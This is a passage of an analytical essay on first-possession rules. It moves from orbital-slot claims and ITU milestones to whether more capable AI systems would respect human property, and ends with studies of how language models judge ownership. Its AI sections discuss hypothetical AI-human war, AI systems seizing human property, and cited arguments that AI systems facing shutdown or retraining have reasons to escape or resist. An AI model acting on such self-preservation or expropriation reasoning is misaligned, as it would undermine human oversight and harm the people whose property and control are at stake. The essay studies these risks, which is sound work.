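Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty seems to rule out claims of this kind. It states that outer space "is not subject to national appropriation", as quoted in the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*. The usual answer is that an entry in the register protects a particular use and doesn't make anyone the owner of an orbit. The government must bring the frequencies into use within seven years, and it loses its priority if the use ends. However, an operator can hold the same position for decades by replacing old satellites, which in practice can come very close to ownership.

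### The Bogotá Declaration and the reserved positions

The most valuable orbit in the 1970s was the geostationary one, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays above one spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites on the same frequencies must keep some distance apart, which limits how many the ring can hold. Only a few states could then launch anything that high.

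In December 1976, representatives of equatorial countries adopted the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), known as the Bogotá Declaration. Colombia, Ecuador, Congo, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, and Brazil attended as an observer. They argued that because the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity, it was a natural resource of the countries below rather than a part of outer space. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, they left the parts above the open sea to humanity as a whole.

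The declaration's argument resembles Hume's rule that the owner of a garden also owns its fruit. It was weak, because the whole Earth's gravity, not just that of the land below, holds a satellite in place. The states with satellites never accepted it. The complaint behind it was much stronger, because banning claims of sovereignty does not stop the faster states from filling the best positions one satellite at a time. The Space Studies Institute quotes a description of the declaration as a "counterpoise" to "de facto appropriation by states with advanced technology".

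The equatorial states also made their case at the ITU's 1977 conference on broadcasting satellites, where they formally stated that its decisions about positions above their territory did not bind them. Other states without satellites asked for a fair share instead of sovereignty. For example, Alban Holguin (1985) sent the UN a resolution by ministers of the Andean countries on the equitable use of frequencies and the geostationary orbit.

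The ITU partly met this demand by reserving positions in the ring, through a 1977 plan for broadcasting satellites in most of the world and a 1988 plan for general communications. These plans give each country a position and some frequencies that it may use at any time, whether or not it can launch a satellite yet. Countries without rockets probably won these reservations because each ITU member has one vote, and because the launching states needed other countries to respect their frequencies. An allotment for every country was also an obvious alternative to first come, first served, whereas sovereignty over the sky above the equator offered most countries nothing.

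The plans were only a partial remedy. They cover only certain frequency bands in the geostationary ring. Most importantly, they don't cover low orbits, where SpaceX and its rivals are now building networks of thousands of satellites. Even in the ring, an allotment is worth little to a country that can't afford a satellite, unless it finds a partner, and in the meantime the position may stand empty although somebody else could use it. The ITU describes efficiency and equity as "not always compatible".

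### Satellites that exist only on paper

Filing a claim costs far less than launching a satellite, so governments have a reason to claim more than they need. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions and later rented some of those it obtained to foreign operators. People in the industry call satellites that exist only in filings "paper satellites". The ITU calls reserving frequencies without using them "warehousing".

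The seven-year limit was meant to prevent this, but it did little to restrain claims for large constellations in low orbit, because a single satellite in a single orbital plane was enough to bring a whole system into use (Zhang 2022, *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*). An online ITU table appears to show that two American filings, for 1,584 satellites each, met this first requirement with one satellite apiece. Allison (2023), in *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration*, describes the surge in filings for large constellations as unprecedented.

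In 2019 the ITU (2019) announced that its members had agreed on deployment milestones for low-orbit and similar systems in certain frequency bands. Under Resolution 35, which contains them, a government that misses a milestone must cut its claim in line with what it has launched:

| Years after filing | Satellites required | If the operator has launched fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One | The claim lapses |
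| 9 | 10% of the total | The claim shrinks to ten times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 50% | It shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| 14 | 100% | It shrinks to the number in orbit |

According to the ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, the milestones should keep the register reasonably close to what is in orbit. A 2023 revision added rules for systems that shrink after passing the last milestone.

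The milestones still leave a strong incentive to claim too much. An operator that files for 1,000 satellites and has launched 60 after nine years keeps a claim to 600. If it only ever wanted 600, it has lost nothing by asking for more. During those nine years, everyone who files later has to plan around satellites that may never exist.

Milestones also change who benefits from the rule. A state without a rocket can compete with one that launches every week if filing is enough, but once a claim depends on deployment, the advantage shifts to whoever launches fastest. Similarly, in Hume's story of the race for the empty city, the slower messenger could win only if his thrown spear counted as possession.

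Britain and Portugal had a similar dispute over land in Africa. The General Act of the Berlin Conference (1885) required a state that took new land on the African coast to establish real authority there, which became known as effective occupation. Portugal claimed a belt of land across the continent from Angola to Mozambique, largely because its explorers had been there first. Britain wanted part of that land and replied that Portugal didn't effectively occupy it, although the Act's rule covered only coasts and Britain had few people there itself. When Portuguese forces moved into the Shire Highlands, in what is now Malawi, Britain sent an ultimatum on 11 January 1890, and Portugal, far too weak to fight, withdrew. Neither government gave any weight to the Africans who already lived there. Britain, as the stronger state, decided what counted as possession, and did so only after it knew which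 land it wanted, whereas the ITU's members agreed on their milestones in advance.

### The filings of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 China filed for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. *China seeks approval to launch massive orbital satellite constellation* (Maruccia) reports that CTC-1 included a request for coordination, while CTC-2 was still at the advance publication stage. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) puts China's filings at about 244,000 satellites, compared with 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made ones in orbit. Anyone who files later for the same orbits and frequencies has to "get in line". But Qianfan, one of China's main rivals to SpaceX's Starlink internet network, had only 201 satellites in orbit by June 2026 (Ling, 2026, *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone*). To complete CTC-1 and CTC-2 within 14 years, China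 would have to launch an average of about 265 satellites a week.

Some experts doubt that China will build all the satellites it has filed for, and see the filings as an attempt to reserve room, according to New Scientist reporting cited in Green Matters' *China Wants to Launch 200,000 Satellites*. The satellite consultant Tim Farrar says that filing first preserves China's freedom to choose later, with "very little penalty". But a filing restrains other operators in practice only if they take it seriously. Rwanda's 2021 filing for 327,000 satellites had little effect on them because they didn't expect Rwanda to launch so many.

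China was also responding to a rival that was far ahead. At the time, SpaceX owned about 9,400 of the 14,300 active satellites. China could file as quickly as SpaceX even though it couldn't launch as fast. Mail.ru's *КНР планирует вывести на орбиту более 200 тысяч спутников*, citing the South China Morning Post, says China filed while accusing SpaceX of crowding shared orbits.

SpaceX proposed its own largest plan a month later, on 30 January 2026, when it applied to launch up to a million more satellites as data centres for AI. They would run on sunlight and communicate mainly by laser. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argued that it needed them to meet surging demand for AI computing. The company already had permission for 15,000 satellites in its second-generation Starlink system. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses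 American satellites, had approved 7,500 of those earlier in January and put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request for that system (FCC, 2026).

Most large filings ask for priority over frequencies, but SpaceX asked to use its frequencies on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It would have to avoid interfering with other operators and couldn't complain if they interfered with it. The scarce resource was mainly room in low orbit, which no international body allots. An operator takes that room by putting satellites in it, and others then have to steer around them. SpaceX also asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deployment deadlines and from the bond that operators can forfeit if they miss them.

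The plan drew more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Amazon, which is building a rival internet network, objected that everyone else would have to "plan around a constellation that may never exist". Amazon also estimated that SpaceX would need more than 220 years to launch all the satellites, according to Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*. The American Astronomical Society warned that the satellites would brighten the night sky and interfere with sensitive instruments. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports other objections about collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit, and injuries from falling debris.

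The FCC rejected the petitions and approved the plan on 25 November 2026, with conditions. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) gives the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. These fall 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after the approval, the same intervals as in the ITU's rules. SpaceX must also submit a final debris plan before it launches any of the satellites to orbits above 600 kilometres. SpaceX had told investors that the technology was "unproven" and might never be commercially viable, according to Ziady's *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*. A similar application from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, was still pending.

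The FCC (2026) had set Amazon a much tighter schedule, requiring it to launch half of the roughly 4,500 satellites in its newer systems by February 2032 and the rest by February 2035. Amazon was also going to miss a 30 July 2026 deadline for its first 1,616 satellites. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCC waived this deadline but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028. Each company wanted strict rules for others' unused claims but not for its own. SpaceX opposed giving Amazon more time, although it had asked for an exemption from deadlines for its own data centres. Amazon attacked SpaceX's plan as unrealistic, although it needed more time itself.

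### How temporary speed becomes a lasting holding

Suppose there are 100 equally good positions, and each goes to whoever fills it first. B can fill one a year. A also fills one in the first year, but its capacity doubles every year. The last column shows how many positions B would end up with if the two sides agreed at that point to divide the remaining ones equally:

| End of year | A holds | B holds | Unclaimed | B's total if they split the rest |
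|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 90 | 48 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 64 | 37 |
| 6 | 63 | 6 | 31 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 93 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

B loses only two positions by waiting three years, but it loses another 30 by waiting from year five to year seven. B therefore has to object while the rule still seems almost harmless. After year seven, B can gain only by taking something A already holds, and A can then appeal to both the status quo and first possession.

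The result may also be dangerous for A. Suppose B later catches up, so that each side has an even chance of winning a war, and that each would lose a tenth of the total value by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to B, while its seven positions are worth 0.07. The division is now far outside the bargaining range, even though nobody used force to create it. If A instead keeps a nine-in-ten chance of winning, fighting is worth nothing to B, and B will accept its seven positions. The rule therefore threatens peace mainly when A's lead is large enough for it to claim nearly all the positions but doesn't last.

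B can't just ignore the rule, because interference would harm its own satellites too. The Bogotá states tried to replace first possession with a principle that favoured themselves, and failed. Countries without satellites did better by asking for reserved positions for every country. China's filings show another possible response, which is to accept the rule and claim as much as possible before the faster side does. This works only as long as a filing gives some priority without satellites in orbit.

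An important objection is that nobody can hold low orbits for long without continuing to launch. Satellites there typically last around five years, so SpaceX would have to launch about 200,000 a year to keep a million in place. If it lost its launch advantage, much of the room would soon open up again. But a company that already has customers and rockets can usually replace a satellite more easily than a newcomer can start a network. The satellite company Viasat made a related argument against a separate SpaceX plan for 15,000 mobile-phone satellites. *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* reports that Viasat told the FCC the expansion would make SpaceX more able, and more inclined, to shut others out of limited orbits and frequencies.

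Claims to lunar orbits and frequencies are at a much earlier stage. On 26 November 2026, an ITU conference in Doha adopted a resolution on lunar exploration proposed by China, Russia and Brazil. According to *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026), it was the ITU's first resolution on radio frequencies for lunar exploration, and ten countries had already filed for lunar satellite networks. The resolution gives no country exclusive use of any band, and the ITU still has to study how much spectrum lunar missions need and how they can share it. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that 179 member states took part in the conference. Most of them have no lunar programme. If they want lunar frequencies or orbits reserved for them, they will probably find that easier to get before the ten countries' networks are in place.

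## Would more capable AI systems respect existing human holdings?

Future AI systems might compete with humans for land, energy and computing power, and their strength could grow much faster than any state's has. Simon Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems could rely on the focal points that states use, but most of his argument concerns how to limit a war that has already started. Other writers have asked whether AI systems would leave human property alone in the first place, and several think the systems would have good reasons to.

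### Goldstein's two commitment problems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because a bargaining model doesn't apply when one side is so powerful that it has no reason to bargain. When Goldstein posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival one can negotiate with. That may be true of the systems he leaves out, but it is less convincing for systems that humans could still harm.

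Goldstein uses Fearon and Powell's bargaining model and thinks humans and AI systems might fail to reach a peaceful deal for three reasons. First, they may disagree about who would win a war, because nobody has ever fought one like it and many people may assume that machines will always obey. The other two reasons are commitment problems, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither trusts the other to keep it.

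Shifts in power create one commitment problem, because humans can expect AI systems to become stronger and then reopen any bargain. Goldstein expects such shifts because more data and computing power predictably improve AI models, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up AI research. He worries most about sudden jumps, citing Fearon's result that two sides can often reach a bargain when power shifts smoothly.

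Some bargains would themselves shift power, as a deal over the Golan Heights would. If humans and AI systems negotiated over an off switch, or over whether the systems may improve themselves, any concession would strengthen one side. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. This seems too pessimistic, because humans could permit self-improvement in small steps, as in Fearon's slicing model. An off switch is harder to divide because it either works or doesn't.

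The other commitment problem, missing focal points, mostly arises once fighting has begun. Goldstein illustrates it with a game in which each side chooses between total and limited war. The payoffs to each side are:

| | The other side fights a total war | The other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You limit the war | 0 | 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States have gained this confidence from conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Following Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), Goldstein argues that such a limit often needs to apply to both sides, so that if one breaks it, the other can respond in kind. For example, an army spares enemy cities partly because the enemy could destroy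 the army's home cities in return.

Humans and AI systems may lack this symmetry. The systems may have no cities or territory, and no civilians, since any general-purpose system could join the fighting. Humans would then have nothing comparable to spare in exchange for their own safety. Data centres may also be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing many people.

Symmetry matters less for dividing resources than for limiting a war. Most of Schelling's players with the blank sheet of paper accepted the smaller prize, but they still won something. A rule that protects owners gives no benefit to an AI system without property. Goldstein comes closest to addressing this problem when he says that, without a territory for AI systems, there may be no obvious way for the two sides to control separate resources.

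### A territory for AI systems

Goldstein suggests that humans could voluntarily create a state for AI systems somewhere like Antarctica, so that any conflict would focus on its borders. He borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. Each human city, for example, could have a matching cluster of computers that the AI side would lose if it destroyed the city. Goldstein would also separate civilian AI systems from military ones, cap the growth of AI capabilities, and limit the use of AI systems to improve AI.

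In the war model, suppose the AI side's territory contains a tenth of everything the two sides value, the AI side has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, and war destroys a fifth of the total. The AI side gains by attacking once its chance of winning passes 12.5 per cent, which is only 2.5 points higher. If it had started with 40 per cent of the total and a 40 per cent chance of winning, the gap would have been ten points. Humans can easily give up a remote and barren territory because it contains little of value, but that also means the AI side has little to lose by going to war.

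After a further jump in capability, the border alone would probably not be enough to prevent a fight. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 50 per cent, it would rather fight than accept less than 40 per cent of the total. The border would still be conspicuous, but it would be far outside the bargaining range.

Whether the border could at least limit the war also depends on the size of the jump. Suppose better weapons raise the AI side's payoff from total war to 0.5 if humans hold back and 0.3 if they don't. Total war is then its best choice whatever humans do. Limited war would no longer be a stable outcome, and a focal point can only help two sides choose between stable outcomes.

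A border also does not slow growth behind it. If the AI side's territory contains chips and power stations, that side can become much stronger without crossing the line. Growing capability would also make any list of what each side's losses are worth go out of date. If better software let the AI side do the same work with a tenth of the chips, it could lose most of its clusters and keep operating, while humans could not replace the people in a city.

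The cap on growth would therefore matter most. It could allow some growth. If each step stayed well below Powell's critical jump, which is 25 points when war destroys a fifth of the total, the two sides would have time to move the border. But someone would have to measure those steps, and Goldstein himself says there is no obvious way to turn test scores into a chance of victory. Companies and states would also gain by secretly exceeding the cap.

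### What an AI system could own

At present, companies own AI systems, which own nothing themselves. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib, a law professor, explains why this could cause conflict. If a company can get a system that does what it wants 80 per cent of the time, it will switch off or retrain one that manages only 70 per cent. Either way, the old system fails to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to escape or resist.

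Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the conflict between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little deterrence if they already expect to lose everything. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as the systems became more capable.

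Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But an AI system could sell people a cure for a disease in exchange for computing time. Billions of small deals like this could make peace worth more to both sides than victory.

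The prospect of future trade protects human property only while humans have something to sell. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a year to an AI system, and the system values each year's trade at 0.9 times the previous year's. All future trade is worth 10, so the system won't give that up to gain 6 by seizing human property. If automation cuts the value of trade to 0.5 a year, future trade is worth only 5, and the system gains more by seizing the property.

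Salib and Goldstein think that humans could remain useful trading partners for longer than many people expect. Even if AI systems become better than people at every task, they may gain by leaving some work to people and spending their own time on more valuable work. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes when this would stop being enough to protect human property. At first glance, AI systems would take a person's property once they could immediately replace that person with something that used it so much better that the gain made up for whatever they lost by stealing it.

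Property might also restrain AI systems by giving them something to lose. *Beyond Control* notes that fines can deter an AI system only if it has assets. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett considers AI systems that are too weak to take over the world and that humans can modify or shut down at any time. He calls their situation desperate and thinks they might try to escape or seek freedom by legal means. They resemble Grafen's animals without territories, which may attack a stronger owner because they expect to gain nothing by waiting. Giving such systems property would reduce the danger only if they trusted humans not to confiscate it.

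It is also unclear who would own the property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that when someone copies an AI system, the result could count as one AI or as several. If every copy could claim unowned things, a first-possession rule would reward whichever system copied itself fastest, much as first-come rules in orbit reward whoever launches most often.

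### Keeping the same rules among themselves

An older argument applies even if humans have nothing to sell. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared a future among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so he cares mainly about whether the locals are law-abiding enough not to rob him. Hanson concluded that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with us, people could live comfortably on their savings, however strange the robots' goals were.

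In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi turns this into an explicit argument about focal points. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.) He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars. They could easily win a war against Alaska, and could change the law to make the seizure legal. His main answer is that everybody else would wonder who was next, and stop working and investing. He expects AI systems to reason the same way about human property, even if humans no longer do any useful work.

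His main historical evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took crops from peasants. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of this the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks also attacked private property in general, while AI systems might take it from just one group.

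The argument could fail if seizing human property adds too little risk to an AI system's own holdings. Suppose a system owns property worth 100 and would gain another 5 from a general seizure of human property. It should leave humans alone if taking part would raise its risk of later losing everything by more than about five percentage points. If humans owned less and its share would be only 1, an increase of about one point would be enough to deter it. Human property may therefore become less tempting as AI systems grow richer, as long as they still expect a seizure to put their own property at risk.

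Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted that more capable AI systems would respect existing human holdings. He suggested that they might take property only from those who produce nothing, so a system that was still working would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that newer systems will eventually make every older one obsolete. An obsolete system would have to live on its savings, like humans, so systems that are still working have a reason to protect the savings of the unproductive. Filan replied that AI systems may be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they might never expect to retire. Assadi thought that people might be upgradable too.

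Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly overtakes everyone else, because it would have nobody to reassure. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI research could suddenly accelerate itself. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Once AI systems do the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. He thinks there is a roughly even chance that *r* for AI has recently been above 1, but that *r* would be lower if researchers couldn't add chips or outside data. He puts the chance of a sudden acceleration at 5 to 10 per cent.

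In the interview he also put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough personal guesses, but they show that he doesn't think AI property rights would make humans safe, even though he strongly supports them.

### Rules that leave out the weak

The main reply is that AI systems could respect one another's property and still take ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out that seeing a farmer take eggs from his hens doesn't lead you to conclude that he will rob you. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored that of people from other cultures. The page also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody would expect its human residents to follow those laws for long.

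If Anyone Builds It adds that AI systems may have better ways to judge whether they can trust one another. They might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new system that both trust. They would then learn little from how another AI system had treated humans, and a seizure of human property would frighten them less.

Schelling's theory also gives this reply some support. A group that seizes property needs a conspicuous place to stop, or its own members will fear for their holdings. The line between humans and AI systems may be conspicuous enough. A line between older and newer AI systems would be much less conspicuous, because it could be drawn in many places. AI systems might therefore feel safe after a seizure that took only human property.

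Historical cases suggest that people can carefully protect rights within their own group for long periods without extending them to others. For generations, American courts enforced contracts and protected property among white people while the law allowed white people to own black people. In New Zealand, Ngāpuhi used muskets against other tribes but not against their own close kin.

Assadi responded to the animal examples by saying that animals can't negotiate and don't follow the rules themselves, whereas humans and AI systems can at least talk to each other. Filan asked why people who know that AI systems may one day have power over them still eat pigs, if they fear setting a bad precedent. Assadi thought most people had never considered this, but that everyone would once AI systems ran the economy. Filan replied that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian, although they have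 certainly thought about AI. This is weak evidence that fear of setting a precedent doesn't restrain people much.

Assadi also observes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock. He thinks AI systems will likewise leave human property alone if both AI systems and humans develop within one system of property. But a government much stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller. If AI systems became the strongest party, no stronger party could protect humans from them.

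Assadi is right that conquerors rarely take everything. He mentions that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and that some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948. His most revealing case is the Cherokee. President Thomas Jefferson wanted them to adopt modern farming so that they would need much less land and the United States could take the rest. Many Cherokee adopted it, along with a government modelled on the American one. But settlers kept moving onto their land, and under President Andrew Jackson the United States broke its treaties with them and expelled them.

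Assadi thinks expelling the Cherokee was irrational even for the United States, because other tribes could no longer trust American promises. This may be true, but the expulsion mainly damaged relations with other tribes, and white Americans remained confident in their own property. The Cherokee had treaties and had adopted many American institutions, and the Supreme Court had sided with them in 1832. If this was not enough to include them in the American system of property, humans can't be confident that a legal system shared with AI would protect them.

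Even Jefferson's plan would have taken most of the land. In the interview, Assadi described it as a partly forced sale that might have left the tribes with about a tenth of their territory, and called it economically rational, though not necessarily just. The land would have been redivided peacefully, but under the threat of something worse. A similar outcome for humans would be much better than extinction, but the AI systems would not have respected existing human holdings.

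The British colonisation of Tasmania is the clearest case of total expropriation that Assadi knows of. He attributes it to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The second reason is doubtful, since a colonial envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to move to Flinders Island. They lost their land even though they were willing to make an agreement.

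Finally, Filan worries about a chain reaction. Each AI system might have only a small chance of seizing human property, say 0.5 per cent, but once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If there were 200 systems and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would seize property would be about 63 per cent. Assadi answers that the others might stop it to protect the property system, as he thinks the US government should have stopped the settlers.

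Assadi's argument is strongest if there are many kinds of AI system and if humans and AI systems are often on the same side of a dispute. He thinks denying AI systems rights would make this less likely, because it would give them all a common grievance against humans. He notes that slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

### If one state pulled ahead

AI may also shift power between states long before any AI system owns property. Each state already has territory, data centres, chips and the weights of its AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run it). These differ a great deal in how well they could serve as a status quo:

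| Holding | Can rivals see who has it? | How could a rival get it? | What happens to it over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes | By invading | It stays in place |
| Data centres | Usually | By capturing them, though they are easier to destroy | They need new chips |
| Chips | Partly | By buying or smuggling them | Better ones replace them |
| Model weights | Rarely | By copying them, which leaves the owner's copy intact | Newer models overtake them |

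Territory is the best focal point of the four, and a data centre gets some protection from being inside a recognised border. But when a company from one state builds a data centre in another, it is unclear which state holds it, because the home state may control the chips and software while the host controls the building and its electricity.

A rule that each side leaves the other's possessions alone works poorly as a focal point for model weights, even though weights may affect the balance of power more than a strip of land does. In Schelling's example, both sides can see whether troops have crossed the river, but a state may not know that a rival has copied its weights. Copying also doesn't deprive the owner of anything except its lead.

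Rivals might agree to freeze their chip counts at current levels, since these are a visible and countable status quo. The leading state would have a reason to accept, since the freeze would preserve its lead, but the lagging state might refuse for the same reason. The freeze also wouldn't stop software from improving. If *r* were above 1 even with a fixed number of chips, one state could pull far ahead without breaking the agreement.

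If a state did pull ahead in this way, its rivals might want to attack the source of its strength. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The reactor was well inside Iraq and Israel wanted none of Iraq's land, so the border did not help prevent the attack. The sabotage of AI projects that the TIME article predicts would be similar, especially if states used cyberattacks, which can slow a rival's project without moving a border or taking anything.

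A recognised border would still matter if the stronger state wanted land. It would be much less useful in a dispute over who may build more capable AI, because neither side can point to an existing division of future capabilities.

### Two measures of the speed of AI progress

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The research group behind it, Epoch AI (September 2026), reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year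 since September 2024.

Neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon measures *p*, the chance of winning a war. Epoch's index has its own scale, so 14 points on it don't equal 14 percentage points of *p*. METR's tasks don't include an enemy who is trying to make the model fail. Winning a war also depends on weapons, electricity, the number of chips and how well the members of each side work together. An AI side might gain almost nothing in *p* from several doublings of the time horizon, then gain a great deal once it could run power stations and chip factories without people.

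Power is also relative, while both measures track the best models in the world. Suppose two states' models double their time horizons every four months, and one state is always eight months behind. Then the leader's horizon is always four times its rival's. Both states' models improve quickly, but *p* might not change. Similarly, if humans can use the newest AI systems to defend themselves, AI systems could score better without becoming more likely to win a war against humans.

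The measures are more useful as a warning about how quickly an agreement could go out of date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, negotiators who met once a year would face systems that could handle tasks eight times as long as at their last meeting. They would not know whether *p* had moved by one point or by 25.

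## How language models judge ownership and bargain from unequal positions

Arguments about whether AI systems would respect human property mostly concern systems that don't exist yet, but researchers have begun to test how today's language models divide disputed property and bargain from strong or weak positions. To rely on the same focal points, people and AI systems first need to recognise roughly the same claims.

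### Who owns a disputed thing

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, wrote 42 short disputes and asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants in each. Respondents could give all 100 to a claimant they considered the sole owner. The instructions asked for intuitive judgments, not legal ones. Each model saw one dispute at a time and answered it five times. The team collected the models' answers in August and September 2026, using recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

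Xiao and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers as one minus the share of points that would have to be moved to turn one answer into the other. If one answer divides 100 points 80–20 and another divides them 50–50, 30 points would have to be moved, so the similarity is 0.7. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. Models' answers were therefore about as similar to people's answers as people's answers were to each other. Models agreed more closely with one another, which might help them coordinate among themselves but wouldn't help them coordinate with people.

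Models also split ownership more evenly than people do. Xiao and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, scaled so that giving everything to one claimant scores 0 and an equal split scores 1. Models averaged 0.788 and people averaged 0.506. With two claimants, those scores correspond to splits of about 76–24 and 89–11.

One dispute resembles Hume's story of the race for the empty city. A digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before A can pick it up. B, who knows nothing of this, later finds the amber nearby and takes it. People largely agreed on giving B all 100 points, leaving A nothing for having almost taken the amber. The models' answers formed two groups, one centred on 40 points for B and the other on 70, with the rest going to A.

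Another dispute tests what Hume called long possession. A inherits a remote cottage and keeps the documents. B thinks the cottage is abandoned, moves in and looks after it for many years, and the neighbours come to regard B as the owner. The consensus among people gave A 89 points, and the consensus among models gave A 45. The models were closer than the people to Hume's rule that long possession eventually defeats an earlier title. But people in countries whose law lets long-term occupiers acquire land might answer differently from the participants in China.

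The neighbours' opinion may have contributed to this gap. When other people in a scenario recognised the later holder as the owner, the later holder's share was about 16 points higher among models and about 4 points lower among people than when they didn't. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of recognition. If recognition does affect models' judgments this much, models might be more likely than people to accept the claim of a party that took something and then got others to treat it as the owner.

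Most of these differences could come from a tendency to compromise rather than a preference for whoever holds a thing now. A model that splits points more evenly than people do will give more to the later holder when people give nearly everything to an earlier owner, and more to the earlier claimant when people give everything to the later finder, as with the amber. Compromise could weaken a possession rule, because if every plausible claimant gets a share, people have a reason to invent plausible claims.

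People split into distinct groups in 14 of the 42 disputes, and models agreed on a single answer in 11 of those 14. For example, when one person forged a sword from another's iron, one group of people gave the smith about 14 points and another gave about 70, while models converged on 70. The models' answer would surprise someone in the first group, even though many other people share it.

Models differed from people about twice as much in disputes over how someone first acquires something as in disputes over things that people make or grow. The first group includes the amber and a jar of old coins that a hired worker digs up in someone else's field. More capable models weren't reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly further from people overall than Phi-4, a much smaller and older model.

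These results are only the models' answers to questions. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether a model that gives the cottage's original owner 45 points would act on that judgment if it controlled the cottage.

Other experiments suggest that models can favour an existing arrangement without placing extra value on their own possessions. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models chose among four ways of dividing a budget between car safety and highway safety, and different versions of the question presented different options as the status quo. All the models showed considerable bias towards the status quo option, though GPT-4o showed less than the others. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models named prices for ordinary goods such as a ceramic mug. They asked less to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one, the reverse of the endowment effect that Gintis used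 to explain why owners fight harder. But several of the models were small, and none actually owned the goods they priced.

### Finding the same answer without talking

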